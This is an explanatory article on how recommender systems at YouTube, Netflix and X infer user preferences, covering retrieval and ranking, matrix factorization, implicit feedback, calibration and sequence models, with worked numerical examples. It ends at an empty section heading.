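# Recommender systems as models of user preferences: how they infer tastes and where their picture of a person misleads

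## What a recommender's picture of a person consists of

A recommender system is software that uses a model of a person to select and order items for her, such as films, songs, news stories, strangers' posts or running shoes. Shops, streaming services and social networks run these systems because their catalogues are too large for anyone to browse. Most people know them as the home page or feed that looks different on a friend's phone. The model comes mostly from her behaviour, such as what she watched, skipped, bought, searched for or rated, and the system uses it to guess what to show her next. Whether the guess is good depends on whether it should capture what she will click, what she likes or what she will be glad to have watched, and people who argue about these systems often have different aims in mind.

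### One evening on a video service

Suppose a viewer, Lena, opens YouTube on her television at half past eight. She scrolls past a football interview, marks a cryptocurrency video "Not interested", and picks a 14-minute video about sourdough, which she watches nearly to the end and likes. Then she searches for knee exercises, because her father has just had an operation, and watches two videos by a physiotherapist. After the second one, YouTube suggests a compilation of car crashes from dashboard cameras. She watches it and two more like it. She falls asleep during the fourth, which lasts 22 minutes and plays to the end.

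YouTube says its system uses the videos a viewer chooses, ignores or dismisses, how long and how much of each one she watches, her searches, likes, shares and comments, the channels she subscribes to, her survey answers, her device and the time of day. So even the football interview leaves a trace. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a recommender that YouTube now uses, shows that a model can receive a watch history as a row of entries, each with a code for the video, the channel's name, the fraction watched, the time watched and a time gap in hours. In that format, the fourth crash compilation is a video that Lena watched in full. The entries don't record whether she was awake or whose knee it was.

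The system infers from such entries which topics and formats Lena favours. It also uses other people's viewing, such as the fact that viewers of one video also watched another. YouTube explains that the suggestions after a video depend mainly on the video that is playing, while the home page relies mainly on watch history. This is why one crash video led to another that evening, and why tomorrow's home page may well offer more videos about crashes and knees, and perhaps one about bread.

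### Retrieval and ranking

An elaborate model would take too long to score billions of videos while a page loads, so engineers split the work. A fast step called retrieval, or candidate generation, cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist, and a slower ranking model puts the shortlist in order. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described a YouTube system whose retrieval step passed on a few hundred videos. The number varies a lot between companies, and *FORGE* (2025) puts the usual shortlist in the tens of thousands.

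Retrieval commonly compares lists of numbers. One network turns the person's history into a list (a vector, or embedding), a second network turns each item into a list of the same length, and the system keeps the items whose lists resemble the person's. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) states the rule formally as keeping item *i* for user *u* if the similarity of their vectors, sim(*f*ᵤ, *f*ᵢ), exceeds a threshold τ. The similarity is often a dot product, found by multiplying the lists position by position and adding the results. If Lena's vector were (0.9, 0.2) and a crash compilation's were (0.8, 0.1), the score would be 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A lecture on tax law at (0.1, 0.7) would score 0.09 + 0.14 = 0.23 and would not be retrieved. Real vectors are much longer. Retrieval can let in some poor matches because the ranking model will push them down, but ranking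 cannot recover a video that retrieval misses.

The ranking model analyzes each candidate more closely to predict an outcome chosen by the company, and that choice matters a great deal. YouTube's 2016 ranking model predicted expected watch time. A blog summary of the YouTube paper, also titled *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), identifies the technique as weighted logistic regression. Ordinary logistic regression on click data estimates the odds of a click, which are clicks divided by non-clicks. The weighted version counts each click once for every second of viewing that followed. Say 1,000 people see a thumbnail, 20 of them click, and each of the 20 watches for 300 seconds. The weighted odds are 6,000 divided by 980, or about 6.1, while the actual average watch time is 6,000 divided by 1,000, or 6.0 seconds. So long as clicks are rare, the odds are close to the average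 watch time, and the system can sort by them. Under this method, Lena's nap adds up to 1,320 seconds of weight in favor of dashcam crash videos.

Social networks tend to predict several actions at once. X, formerly Twitter, collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network. A model then estimates the probability of each kind of engagement, which is behaviour the platform counts and tries to predict, such as clicking, liking, replying or watching longer. The post's score is a weighted combination of these probabilities, roughly *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) and so on. X published the code for this in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* describes the same sequence for short videos, in which the system gathers the available videos and then ranks them by predicted interest.

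Many systems end with a re-ranking step that, according to *E2E-GRec* (2025), brings in business objectives such as diversity, fairness and monetization. So a home page is only partly a portrait of its viewer, because it also reflects the company's wish for variety or revenue.

Recommenders are becoming less strictly divided into stages. In the system that He and colleagues describe, every video has a short code derived from its text, images and sound, and videos that people watch together have similar codes. A language model uses the viewer's history to generate the codes of videos she may click next, and the system then looks up the matching videos. This replaces the comparison of vectors but still produces a shortlist. *TGR* (2026) lists newer systems in which one model does both retrieval and ranking, on the argument that separately trained stages lose information from one stage to the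 next.

### A short history

In 1979, Elaine Rich built Grundy, a book recommender that asked readers questions and sorted them into stereotypes. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008), though, calls Tapestry, a project of the early 1990s, the first recommender system. Tapestry's developers coined the term "collaborative filtering" for inferring one person's tastes from the behaviour of many. Early systems looked for like-minded users, while later ones looked for similar items, which scaled better and made suggestions easier to explain. Netflix ran a public competition from 2006 to 2009 to predict its customers' film ratings, and *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, by Koren and Bell, recounts how matrix factorization, which represents each person and each film as a short list of numbers, became the preferred method. Recommenders were already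 starting to rely less on ratings and more on behaviour. YouTube began to use watch time in 2012, after finding that people click on many videos they do not go on to watch. By 2016 it used deep neural networks in both stages of its recommendation pipeline, and by late 2025 it used a language model to retrieve both long and short videos.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what a user deliberately tells the system about an item or topic, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up, a survey answer or Lena's "Not interested". Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company records without asking, such as views, watch time, skips, searches, purchases and mouse movements. Lena gave explicit feedback only twice all evening, and the rest of her feedback was implicit. This imbalance is normal because rating something takes more effort than watching it.

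Hu and colleagues, who built a television recommender from viewing records alone, explain why behaviour needs different handling from ratings. Viewing records do not show dislikes, since someone who did not watch a programme may hate it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out. Behaviour is also a poor guide to motive, because a shopper may buy a book as a gift and a television may play while the viewer sleeps. Five stars express a stronger preference than three, but someone may watch a series every week without liking it more than a film she saw once and loved. Hu and colleagues therefore treat repeated viewing as a reason to be more confident that a viewer likes a programme, not as a measure of how much she likes it.

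Unlike their television data, a modern feed's data includes exposure, meaning which items appeared on the user's screen, so the company can distinguish items the user ignored from items the user never saw. Exposure data does not explain why the user ignored an item, and a completed view does not explain why the user finished one. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that a person may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her, or because she is checking whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably tell these apart.

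Companies rely on implicit feedback anyway, partly because there is so much of it. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), the industry has also largely moved away from systems that use ratings because they were less effective at predicting what users do. That is a fair reason if the aim is prediction, but ratings may still be better evidence of something other than behavior.

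### The hidden representation and the readable profile

"What the algorithm thinks of me" can refer to the user representation, a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a person. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* describes how X computes this list from a user's features and engagement history, then searches for posts with similar representations. The numbers have no labels, and training sets them to whatever values help the model's predictions. Researchers sometimes find a recognisable taste in these latent factors, but the method doesn't require this.

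The other object is the interest profile, a readable list of topics that a system has inferred about a person. In December 2025, Instagram launched an editable one called "Your Algorithm", which shows users which topics their stream of short videos favours and lets them change the list (Leech, 2026, *How to train your algorithm*). Google has been building its own controls for Search and its Discover feed.

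The profile differs from the representation. If Lena finishes almost anything she starts after eleven at night, a model can learn that pattern and use it, but no topic list would include it. The list might include "knee surgery", which is a sensible label for her searches but describes her poorly. Editing the list also has limits. Trattner notes that when Meta brought written instructions to Facebook in October 2026, it explained that the system combines them with the signals it already has.

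### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces the idea to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. A reflective preference is one that she would endorse after thinking about it, with adequate information and self-control. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (2024) calls much the same thing "considered preferences" and adds the condition that the person has a richer set of options, because people can only choose among the things they notice.

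A month later, crash compilations fill more of Lena's evenings than anything else, so her revealed preference is for crashes. When a survey asks what she would like to see more of, she ticks "science documentaries" without much thought, because she feels she ought to watch them. Then one Sunday she scrolls back through her history and sees that she has not finished a single documentary. She also cannot remember enjoying the crashes much. She opens the app to unwind after work, and on reflection she would choose to watch a baking video or two and have the television off by ten. A system could build a different home page from each of these three preferences, and each page would have some claim to be what she wants.

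Some writers use only two categories. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), for example, models a user as having one utility function that drives her choices and another for what she genuinely wants. Either stated preferences or long-term benefit can fill the second role. This is enough for many purposes, but not for Lena's case, because her survey answer was wrong about her in its own way. A system that followed it would fill her page with documentaries she does not want even on reflection.

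There is a reasonable case for trusting what people do over what they say. Ticking a box takes almost no effort, and people like to look good even to a survey, whereas watching something for an hour uses up part of their evening. What people would endorse on reflection is harder to learn than either. No log contains it, so a researcher has to approximate it, for example by asking people later or giving them time to think. Reflection also doesn't always favour self-improvement (Lena's did not pick the documentaries). These are good reasons for caution about any claim to know what someone would endorse, but Lena is still not glad she watched the crashes.

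### Three tests of accuracy

"Accurate" can therefore mean at least three things when people say it of a recommender, and each has its own test.

The prediction test checks whether the model forecasts behaviour. An engineer can withhold Lena's most recent evening of viewing from the model, have it rank the videos she might have watched, and check how high it ranked the ones she did watch. The logs already contain all the data needed, which partly explains why companies run this test constantly.

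The description test is whether the system's account of a person's interests is right. To apply it, somebody has to show Lena the list and ask her. "Baking" is correct, but "knee surgery" is not really an interest. If she has sung in a choir for ten years without ever looking up choral music on YouTube, the list will lack one of her main interests.

A recommender passes the endorsement test if what it selects matches what the person would want on reflection. If a model puts a crash compilation at the top of Lena's page at half past ten and she clicks it, the model has passed the prediction test but failed this one. She might also scroll past a page of baking videos on a tired Tuesday, even though she would endorse it on a Sunday. A company that looks only at clicks would then conclude that the baking page was worse.

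Training on clicks and views assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what users want, need or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) spells out this assumption and disputes it. If the proxy were perfect, the prediction and endorsement tests would always agree. YouTube says its system has two goals, helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction, and it runs surveys because watch time alone doesn't show whether viewers are satisfied. Until someone measures how much the tests' results differ in practice, a good score on one is weak evidence about the others.

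## How tastes are learned from viewing and purchase histories

One person's viewing history gives little evidence of whether she would like films she has never heard of, so recommenders also use other people's histories. They assume that people who agreed in the past will agree again. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates the idea with a viewer called Joe, who likes three films. The system finds three other people who liked them too and looks at what else they enjoyed. All three liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends that to Joe first, and two of them liked *Dune*, so it recommends that next.

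The simplest form of collaborative filtering needs no description of the films it recommends, so it can also recommend jazz records or lawnmowers. But it has no history to learn from when a film is new or a person has just signed up, which engineers call the cold start problem.

A variant compares films instead of people. Two films count as similar if the same viewers tend to rate them alike. The system predicts Joe's rating of an unseen film by averaging his ratings of similar films, giving more weight to the more similar ones. If he gave five stars to a film with similarity 0.8 and two stars to a film with similarity 0.2, the prediction is (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 4.4 stars.

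Both methods depend on overlap, so two people who love slow Scandinavian crime dramas can appear unrelated if they have never watched the same one. Matrix factorization avoids this problem. It starts with a table that has a row for each person, a column for each film, and a rating in the few cells where one exists. It replaces the table with a short vector for each person and each film, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. For a million people and 10,000 films, the table has ten billion cells, while vectors of 50 numbers each contain about 50 million numbers in total. That is far too few to store every cell separately, so training has to find patterns that many people share. The two crime fans end up with similar vectors because other viewers have watched dramas from both their lists.

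### One rating, one correction

The model predicts the rating that person *u* will give item *i* as

r̂ᵤᵢ = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + pᵤ·qᵢ

where μ is the average of all ratings, bᵤ is how far this person tends to rate above or below it, bᵢ is how far this item tends to land above or below it, and pᵤ and qᵢ are the two vectors. The b terms, called biases, do a lot of the work. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* does 0.5 better than average, and Joe is a harsh critic who rates 0.3 lower than most. That puts his rating of *Titanic* at 3.9 before the model has considered his taste at all. Only the dot product pᵤ·qᵢ concerns the match between this person and this film.

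Take a viewer and a film with these values:

- μ = 3.5, bᵤ = 0.2, bᵢ = −0.1
- pᵤ = (1.0, −0.5)
- qᵢ = (0.8, 0.4)

The dot product is 1.0 × 0.8 + (−0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6, and the prediction is 3.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 4.2 stars. The viewer watches the film and gives it 3. The error *e*, the actual rating minus the prediction, is −1.2.

Training looks for the vectors and biases that make such errors small across all known ratings. It minimizes

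Σ [(rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² + λ(|pᵤ|² + |qᵢ|² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²)]

Squaring the error weights large errors more heavily than small ones. The rest of the formula is regularization, a penalty on large numbers that keeps the model from fitting a handful of ratings too closely. Engineers set the penalty's strength, λ, by testing several values on ratings held back from training.

To reduce the loss, the system asks how it changes when pᵤ changes. The slope of e² with respect to pᵤ is −2e·qᵢ, and the slope of the penalty is 2λpᵤ. Stepping downhill, with the factor of 2 folded into the step size γ, gives the update

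pᵤ ← pᵤ + γ(e·qᵢ − λpᵤ)

and the item's vector gets the mirror image, qᵢ ← qᵢ + γ(e·pᵤ − λqᵢ).

With a step of 0.1 and no regularization, the disappointing film moves the viewer's vector from (1.0, −0.5) to (1.0 − 0.096, −0.5 − 0.048) = (0.904, −0.548). If nothing else changed, the model would now predict about 4.1 for the same film, so one bad rating has only a small effect. The update also changes predictions for films she hasn't seen. For one at (0.9, 0.3), the taste part of the prediction drops from 0.75 to about 0.65. The rated film's own vector moves to (0.68, 0.46), which slightly changes its predicted rating for everyone else. The algorithm repeats these updates for all the ratings, looping through them many times.

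### When there are no ratings

Most histories contain no stars to predict. Hu and colleagues turn each record in their television data into two numbers. The first is a yes/no preference, aᵤᵢ, which is 1 if the person watched any of programme *i* and 0 if she watched none of it. The second is the system's confidence in that answer:

cᵤᵢ = 1 + αrᵤᵢ

Here rᵤᵢ is the amount watched, so 0.7 means 70% of the programme and 2 means two complete viewings. Setting α to 40 worked well in the experiments, and gives a confidence of 29 for 70% of a programme, 41 for a full viewing and 81 for two. A programme the person never watched counts as a "no" with a confidence of 1.

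The loss weights each squared error by this confidence:

Σ cᵤᵢ(aᵤᵢ − pᵤ·qᵢ)² + λ(Σ|pᵤ|² + Σ|qᵢ|²)

Suppose the model gives a score of 0.2 to a programme that someone watched once. The error is 0.8, and the penalty is 41 × 0.64, or about 26. If the model gives 0.8 to a programme they never watched, the error is just as large but the penalty is only 0.64. This smaller penalty lets the model give high scores to programmes a person hasn't watched, which it must do to recommend something new.

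The noes are weak evidence, but without them every remaining answer would be a "yes", and a model could fit the data by predicting that everybody likes everything. Noes also far outnumber yeses. Hu and colleagues had about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes, or 5.1 billion pairs, of which only about 32 million involved any viewing. They gave every "no" the same confidence to save computation, though they suggest a more careful system would vary it, perhaps according to whether the programme was available to the household.

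With billions of pairs, correcting one at a time would take too long. Hu and colleagues instead hold all the item vectors fixed and solve for the best vector for each person, then hold the people fixed and solve for the items, and repeat about ten times. The solution for a person is

pᵤ = (QᵀCᵤQ + λI)⁻¹QᵀCᵤaᵤ

where Q stacks up the item vectors, Cᵤ holds her confidences, I is the identity matrix and aᵤ is her column of yeses and noes. If she has watched nothing, aᵤ is all zeros and so is her vector.

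Hu and colleagues tested the confidence weights by training on four weeks of viewing, ranking the programmes for each household, and measuring how far down the ranking the following week's new choices fell. Zero would be the top, and a random order would average 50%. With 100 factors (numbers per vector), the full model averaged 8.56%. A model using the same yes/no answers without confidence weights averaged 10.49%, and one that treated the amount watched as a rating averaged 13.40%. This is decent evidence for separating how much someone watched from how much they liked it, though it comes from one television service.

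When programmes played one after another and nobody touched the remote, Hu and colleagues also gave the later ones less weight. The third in a row counted half, and the fourth about 12%. The crash compilation that Lena slept through was the fourth in its row, so it would have barely counted. The rule would also discount a fourth episode that someone stayed up late to watch.

Their formula also helps explain recommendations. Substituting the solution for pᵤ into the prediction turns it into a sum over the programmes a person has watched, each contributing its confidence multiplied by its similarity to the candidate. For one household, the main reasons for recommending *Spider-Man* were *Batman* and *Superman* cartoons, followed by *Pinky and the Brain*. The top five programmes accounted for only 40% of that recommendation. The sum also shows that the factor model is close to the older method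 of comparing items, except that its similarities are learned and differ from person to person.

### What the factors are not

Koren and colleagues plotted films along the first two factors they found in Netflix's ratings, and the resulting map is surprisingly easy to interpret. The horizontal axis runs from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, to serious films with strong female leads, such as *Sophie's Choice*. The vertical axis runs from quirky independent films at the top to formulaic mainstream ones at the bottom. Someone looking at this map might naturally take the first number in a viewer's vector to be her taste for serious drama.

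The training doesn't support that reading, because nothing in it fixes where the axes go. A prediction uses the two vectors only through their dot product, which depends on their lengths and the angle between them. If the system rotates every person and every item by the same amount, all the lengths and angles stay as they were. In symbols, a rotation R satisfies RᵀR = I, so

(Rpᵤ)·(Rqᵢ) = pᵤᵀRᵀRqᵢ = pᵤ·qᵢ

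In the earlier example, a quarter turn, which sends any point (x, y) to (−y, x), moves the viewer from (1.0, −0.5) to (0.5, 1.0) and the film from (0.8, 0.4) to (−0.4, 0.8). The new dot product is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, the same as before, although the viewer's second number has gone from negative to positive. Regularization penalizes both versions equally, since it depends only on length, which the turn doesn't change.

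Koren and colleagues drew their map using the most important dimensions of the decomposition. That is a sensible convention, and the contrast between *Freddy vs. Jason* and *Sophie's Choice* is really in the data, but the analyst chooses the convention and a recommender doesn't need one. Rotating the axes changes the individual numbers in each vector but preserves which films lie close together and how nearly a person's vector points towards them. It is therefore meaningful to say that her vector points towards crash compilations, but not that her seventh number is high. Someone who obtained her own vector without the item vectors would learn next to nothing from it.

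### Newcomers and mixed tastes

Even with accurate data, this way of modelling people distorts their tastes in some predictable ways. One distortion comes from regularization, a penalty that keeps the model from treating a single five-star rating as a passion for every similar film. The same penalty makes the model understate real tastes until it has a lot of evidence for them.

The penalty pulls the model's estimate of a viewer's taste toward zero, an effect statisticians call shrinkage, and the pull weakens as she rates more films. Suppose there is a single factor, and she rates only films with a value of 1 on it, each exactly one star higher than the biases predict. Her true value is therefore 1. With *n* ratings and a penalty λ applied once to her vector, the model chooses its estimate *p* to minimize n(1 − p)² + λp², which gives p = n/(n + λ). If λ is 5, the estimate is 0.17 of a star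 after one rating, half a star after five and 0.9 after 45.

The arithmetic fits Hu and colleagues' loss, which applies the penalty once per person. Koren and colleagues' update applies it at every rating, so the pull does not fade in the same way as a person's history grows. Under that update, a newcomer stays near the average largely because training has had few ratings with which to move her vector from its starting point, which is usually close to zero. In both cases, a vector near zero makes the taste term negligible. When the data are ratings, only the biases remain, so the newcomer sees the films that everyone rates highly. This first guess is hard to improve on, but it poorly describes people with unusual tastes. It also takes longest to correct for them, because the films that would reveal their tastes are not at the top of their pages.

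Hu and colleagues found that longer viewing histories mostly didn't improve predictions. Predictions were noticeably worse for households with almost no viewing, but about equally accurate for all the others, including the heaviest viewers. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because several people often watch a heavily used television, so a long history mixes different tastes.

A single vector represents mixed tastes badly. Suppose a model with a single factor places *Sophie's Choice* at 1 and *Freddy vs. Jason* at −1, and a household rates both films one star above expectation. To fit the household's position p on that factor, the model minimizes (1 − p)² + (1 + p)², which gives p = 0. The household loves both kinds of film, but the model represents it as having no feelings about either. The same can happen with one person, since plenty of individuals like both.

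More factors help, since the model may find another direction on which both films score well. Hu and colleagues' results kept improving up to 200 factors, the most they tried. But adding factors does not remove the blurring. Suppose hymns lie at (1, 0), heavy metal at (0, 1), and a listener who loves both at (0.7, 0.7). Hymns and heavy metal each score 0.7 for her. An album of hymns played by a metal band, at (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.98 and goes to the top of her list, even if she dislikes it.

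### How 70% romance becomes 100%

Another distortion comes from how the system picks from its predictions, so it arises even if the model captures a person's tastes perfectly. Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, imagines someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. A fair list of ten would seem to have about seven romances and three action films. He calls such a list calibrated because its proportions match those of the viewing history.

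Suppose 70% of the films a viewer plays are romances and 30% are action films, and the system has to guess the genre of each film she plays next from these proportions alone. If it always guesses romance, it is right 70% of the time. If it guesses at random, choosing romance 70% of the time and action 30% of the time, its guesses reflect her tastes more faithfully, but only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them are right.

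Real systems use more than genres, so Steck adds the popularity of individual films. The chance that she plays a particular film is the chance that she picks its genre multiplied by the chance that she picks that film within the genre. In MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, he found that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. This viewer is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to choose romance as action. If the top romance and the top action film are equally popular within their genres, she is still 2.33/2.1, or about 1.1, times as likely to choose the tenth romance as the top action film. A system that recommends the ten films she is most likely to choose will therefore recommend ten romances, even if all its probabilities are correct.

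Steck then looked for the effect in MovieLens ratings. He treated ratings of four stars or more as plays, which gave him about ten million plays by 140,000 people, and trained a matrix factorization model with 50 factors. Some users got fairly balanced lists. For the tenth of users with the least balanced lists, documentaries made up about 3% of their viewing histories but almost none of their top 50 recommendations. Musicals and westerns were also underrepresented, while action and science fiction mostly took up a larger share of the lists than of the histories.

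His remedy re-ranks the finished predictions. It builds the list one film at a time, choosing the film that maximizes

(1 − w) × (sum of predicted scores) − w × (mismatch)

where *w* sets how much calibration matters. The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(g) log[p(g)/q(g)], which compares each genre's share of the history, p(g), with its share of the list, q(g). Steck blends a little of the history into q so that the formula never divides by zero. For the 70/30 viewer, a list of seven romances and three action films has a mismatch of 0. Eight and two gives 0.03, and ten romances give about 1.13. The measure is deliberately harsh about leaving a minor interest out altogether.

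With *w* at 0.5, the average mismatch in the top ten fell from 0.677 to 0.274, while the share of held-out plays that the list included fell only from 0.209 to 0.199, which seems worthwhile. At 0.99, the mismatch fell to 0.054, but the share included dropped to 0.090, less than half the original. These results come from old ratings, so they show a trade-off between two statistics and don't measure how much viewers would value the change.

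Calibration also measures recommendations against a person's history, which may be out of date. Lin et al. (2024) describe a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers before moving to historical novels and then science fiction. A list that matched the genre proportions of all ten years would be well calibrated, but it would consist mostly of spy thrillers, even though her tastes have changed. Steck's formula can give recent plays more weight. He also suggests mixing in genres the person has never tried, since recommendations that exactly matched her history would limit her to genres she already knows.

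### Reading the history in order

The models so far mostly ignore the order of a person's history. Koren and colleagues did let a person's biases and vector change over time, because a fan of psychological thrillers may be a fan of crime dramas a year later. But they also described building part of the person's vector by adding up vectors for the items she chose, and that sum is the same whatever the order. If Lena went from knee exercises to car crashes, the sum would be the same as if she had chosen them in the reverse order, although the order might matter a good deal for what she chooses next.

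A sequence model treats the history as a series of events. Most current ones use the transformer, the network design behind large language models, and predict a person's next action much as a language model predicts the next word. In *One model to rule recommendations*, Feng (2025) describes how Netflix does this with its foundation model, a large shared model that supplies many smaller ones. Each event records when it happened, where (the country, the device, and the page and row on the screen) and what the person did, including the title, the type of action and how long it lasted. The system shortens the raw history and converts each event into a vector.

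The next step, attention, sets how much weight each past event gets at the current moment. The standard method compares a vector for the current moment with a vector for each event and gives each pair a score, usually a dot product. It then raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1. In an invented example, Lena's history is sourdough, knee exercises, knee exercises, and the scores are 0, 1 and 2. The weights are then 9%, 24% and 67%, so the summary of Lena at that moment mostly reflects the knee exercises. If she were using a tablet in the kitchen on a Sunday morning, the same three events might score 2, 0 and 0, and sourdough would get 79%. A transformer repeats this process over several layers and learns from the data which comparisons to make.

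The model uses this summary to assign a probability to each possible next title. In training, the system compares these probabilities with the actual next event and adjusts the model's parameters by gradient steps like the one for the disappointing film. A single history provides many training examples, because the model can predict the second event from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. Netflix can also have the model predict the type of action, its duration or the time of the next play. Training the model to predict several steps ahead was meant to keep it from fitting the person's immediate next action too closely. Feng reports that this brought a notable improvement but gives no figure.

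Netflix can give some events more influence than others in the loss, or leave certain kinds out. This is a newer form of the confidence weighting that 1 + αr provided for television records.

The summary, a vector called the hidden state, represents the user. Netflix stores these vectors for other teams and has to decide how often to refresh them and how to keep them stable. A vector that changes with every event reflects a change of mood quickly but is a less reliable record of long-term tastes.

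Other companies have taken a similar approach. X (2026) ranks its For You feed with a transformer adapted from Grok-1, a language model whose code and weights are public. According to Mintlify's *Welcome to the X For You Feed Algorithm*, a guide to the published code, the model learns what is relevant entirely from sequences of engagement, without hand-designed features. To choose advertisements, Meta (2025) has built GEM, a model inspired by language models and trained on thousands of graphics processors.

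*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Netflix ranking model that starts from an open-source language model and reads a member's history as text. Netflix first trains it on the catalogue and members' behaviour, then trains it to rank titles, a step it repeats more often. The text includes long plays and thumbs-up in full, summarises binges and leaves out very short plays. It either drops older history or reduces it to a brief note on the member's interests. Editing cut the text from about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,700 with almost no loss of ranking quality. Adding more past events helped up to a point and then made little difference.

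In a four-week test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, this model beat the existing ranker by 0.006% on the company's main online measure. That difference is statistically significant at Netflix's size, and the new model used far fewer ranking examples and input signals, though it needed considerable pretraining. The gain is too small to suggest that the old ranker had been badly wrong about people's tastes, at least by that measure.

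### What reading in order fixes

Shrinkage affects a sequence model less. The model computes a person's vector from whatever history exists, using parameters learned from everyone, rather than training a separate vector for each person that starts near zero and moves only as evidence accumulates. If a newcomer watches two episodes of a Korean drama, the model can draw on what thousands of earlier viewers did after a similar start. Its prediction is still an average, though over a narrower group, and it won't reflect how a newcomer differs from that group until her own history shows it.

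Using a language model can also bring back the bias towards popular titles. Li and colleagues found that off-the-shelf language models recommend globally popular titles too often, and training on members' behaviour is partly meant to correct this. New titles have no viewing history, so Netflix also gives the model information about their content.

The biggest improvement is with mixed tastes. A person's vector can now change with the setting, leaning towards one taste on the kitchen tablet and another on the television at night. It can also follow changes in taste over the years. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations (2025)*, a study of Netflix, borrows from transformers to allow for such shifts, tracking consumption histories instead of giving every user a fixed vector.

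Li and colleagues' model still blurs tastes together, because it compresses the whole text into one vector for each request and scores every title against it. If a family opens Netflix on Saturday evening and nothing in the context indicates who is watching, that vector has to cover all of them. Trimming old history creates a different problem, since an interest that surfaces once a year, such as Christmas films, may be missing when December comes. A model that follows recent events closely can also give too much weight to one unusual evening.

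Reading a person's history in order does little for calibration. A sequence model may predict more accurately that tonight is an action night, and over many evenings that could bring the action films back. But on an evening when it puts romance at 70% and action at 30%, sorting by probability still crowds out the action films, as in Steck's example. Netflix adjusts the training weights to balance films, series, games, live events and podcasts, but it does so to meet its goals for the catalogue, not to match each member's own proportions. Feng mentions research on generating a whole collection of titles together, which would let the system account for variety as it builds the list. Steck's re-ranking can already be used for this purpose, and because it needs only the finished scores and the genres, it can be applied to a transformer's output as easily as to a matrix factorization model's.

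## How well the models predict choices, and what noise in the records hides

In the prediction test, researchers hide some records from a model and have it predict them. The hidden records count as the right answers, but some of them misrepresent the people they describe.

### Star errors and top-ten lists

When the hidden records are star ratings, the usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. If a model predicts 3.8, 3.0, 4.4 and 3.2 stars for four hidden films and the viewer gave them 4, 2, 5 and 3, the errors are 0.2, −1.0, 0.6 and −0.2. Their squares average 0.36, and the square root of that is 0.6 stars. The average miss, ignoring sign, is 0.5 stars. RMSE is higher because squaring makes the one-star miss count for more than the other three put together.

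A home page can show only a few films out of thousands, so many tests instead measure whether the hidden item comes near the top of the model's list. For example, a test might hide the last film each of five people chose and have the model rank the catalogue for each person. If the hidden films land at positions 1, 2, 7, 14 and 60, three of the five are in the top ten, so the hit rate at 10 is 60%, while the hit rate at 5 is 40%. When a test hides several items per person, recall at *k* is the share of them that appears in the top *k*. Another common measure, NDCG, weights higher positions more heavily. A single hidden item scores 1/log₂(position + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.33 for seventh. With a cutoff at ten, the other two films score zero and the average across the five people is 0.39.

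These figures are hard to interpret without knowing which films the hidden film was ranked against. Some researchers rank it against about 100 random films instead of the whole catalogue. Random guessing would then put it in the top ten about 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% in a catalogue of 10,000. Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, list this sampling among the field's bad practices. They also warn that splitting each person's history separately into training and test data can let a model learn from what other people did after the choice it is predicting.

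### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings with an RMSE 10% lower than that of its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings that some 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. Cinematch's error on the final test was 0.9525 stars, which made the target 0.8572. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a team that included Koren and Bell, won in 2009 with an error of 0.8567, using a blend of hundreds of models. A rival team matched that error to four decimal places but submitted its entry about twenty minutes later.

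The winners reduced the typical error by about a tenth of a star. Predicting each film's average rating for everybody gave an error of about 1.05 stars, so the winning blend improved on unpersonalized predictions by only a fifth of a star. That hardly matters for a single film, but even a tenth of a star can reverse the order of two films predicted at 4.1 and 4.0, and in a large catalogue many films near the top are that close. RMSE doesn't show whether the new order is better, because it gives as much weight to errors on films that no sensible system would recommend as to errors on films near the top.

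Netflix never deployed the full winning blend, but it did adopt two methods from an earlier stage of the contest, matrix factorization and a neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico of Netflix explained on the company's blog in 2012 that the final blend's extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. Netflix had also moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, so it could now see what people played. *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018) quotes another of the blog's arguments, that ranking by predicted rating can exclude films a member would want to watch but might not rate highly. For example, someone may give a war documentary five stars but prefer to watch a three-star comedy on a given evening.

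### New models and old baselines

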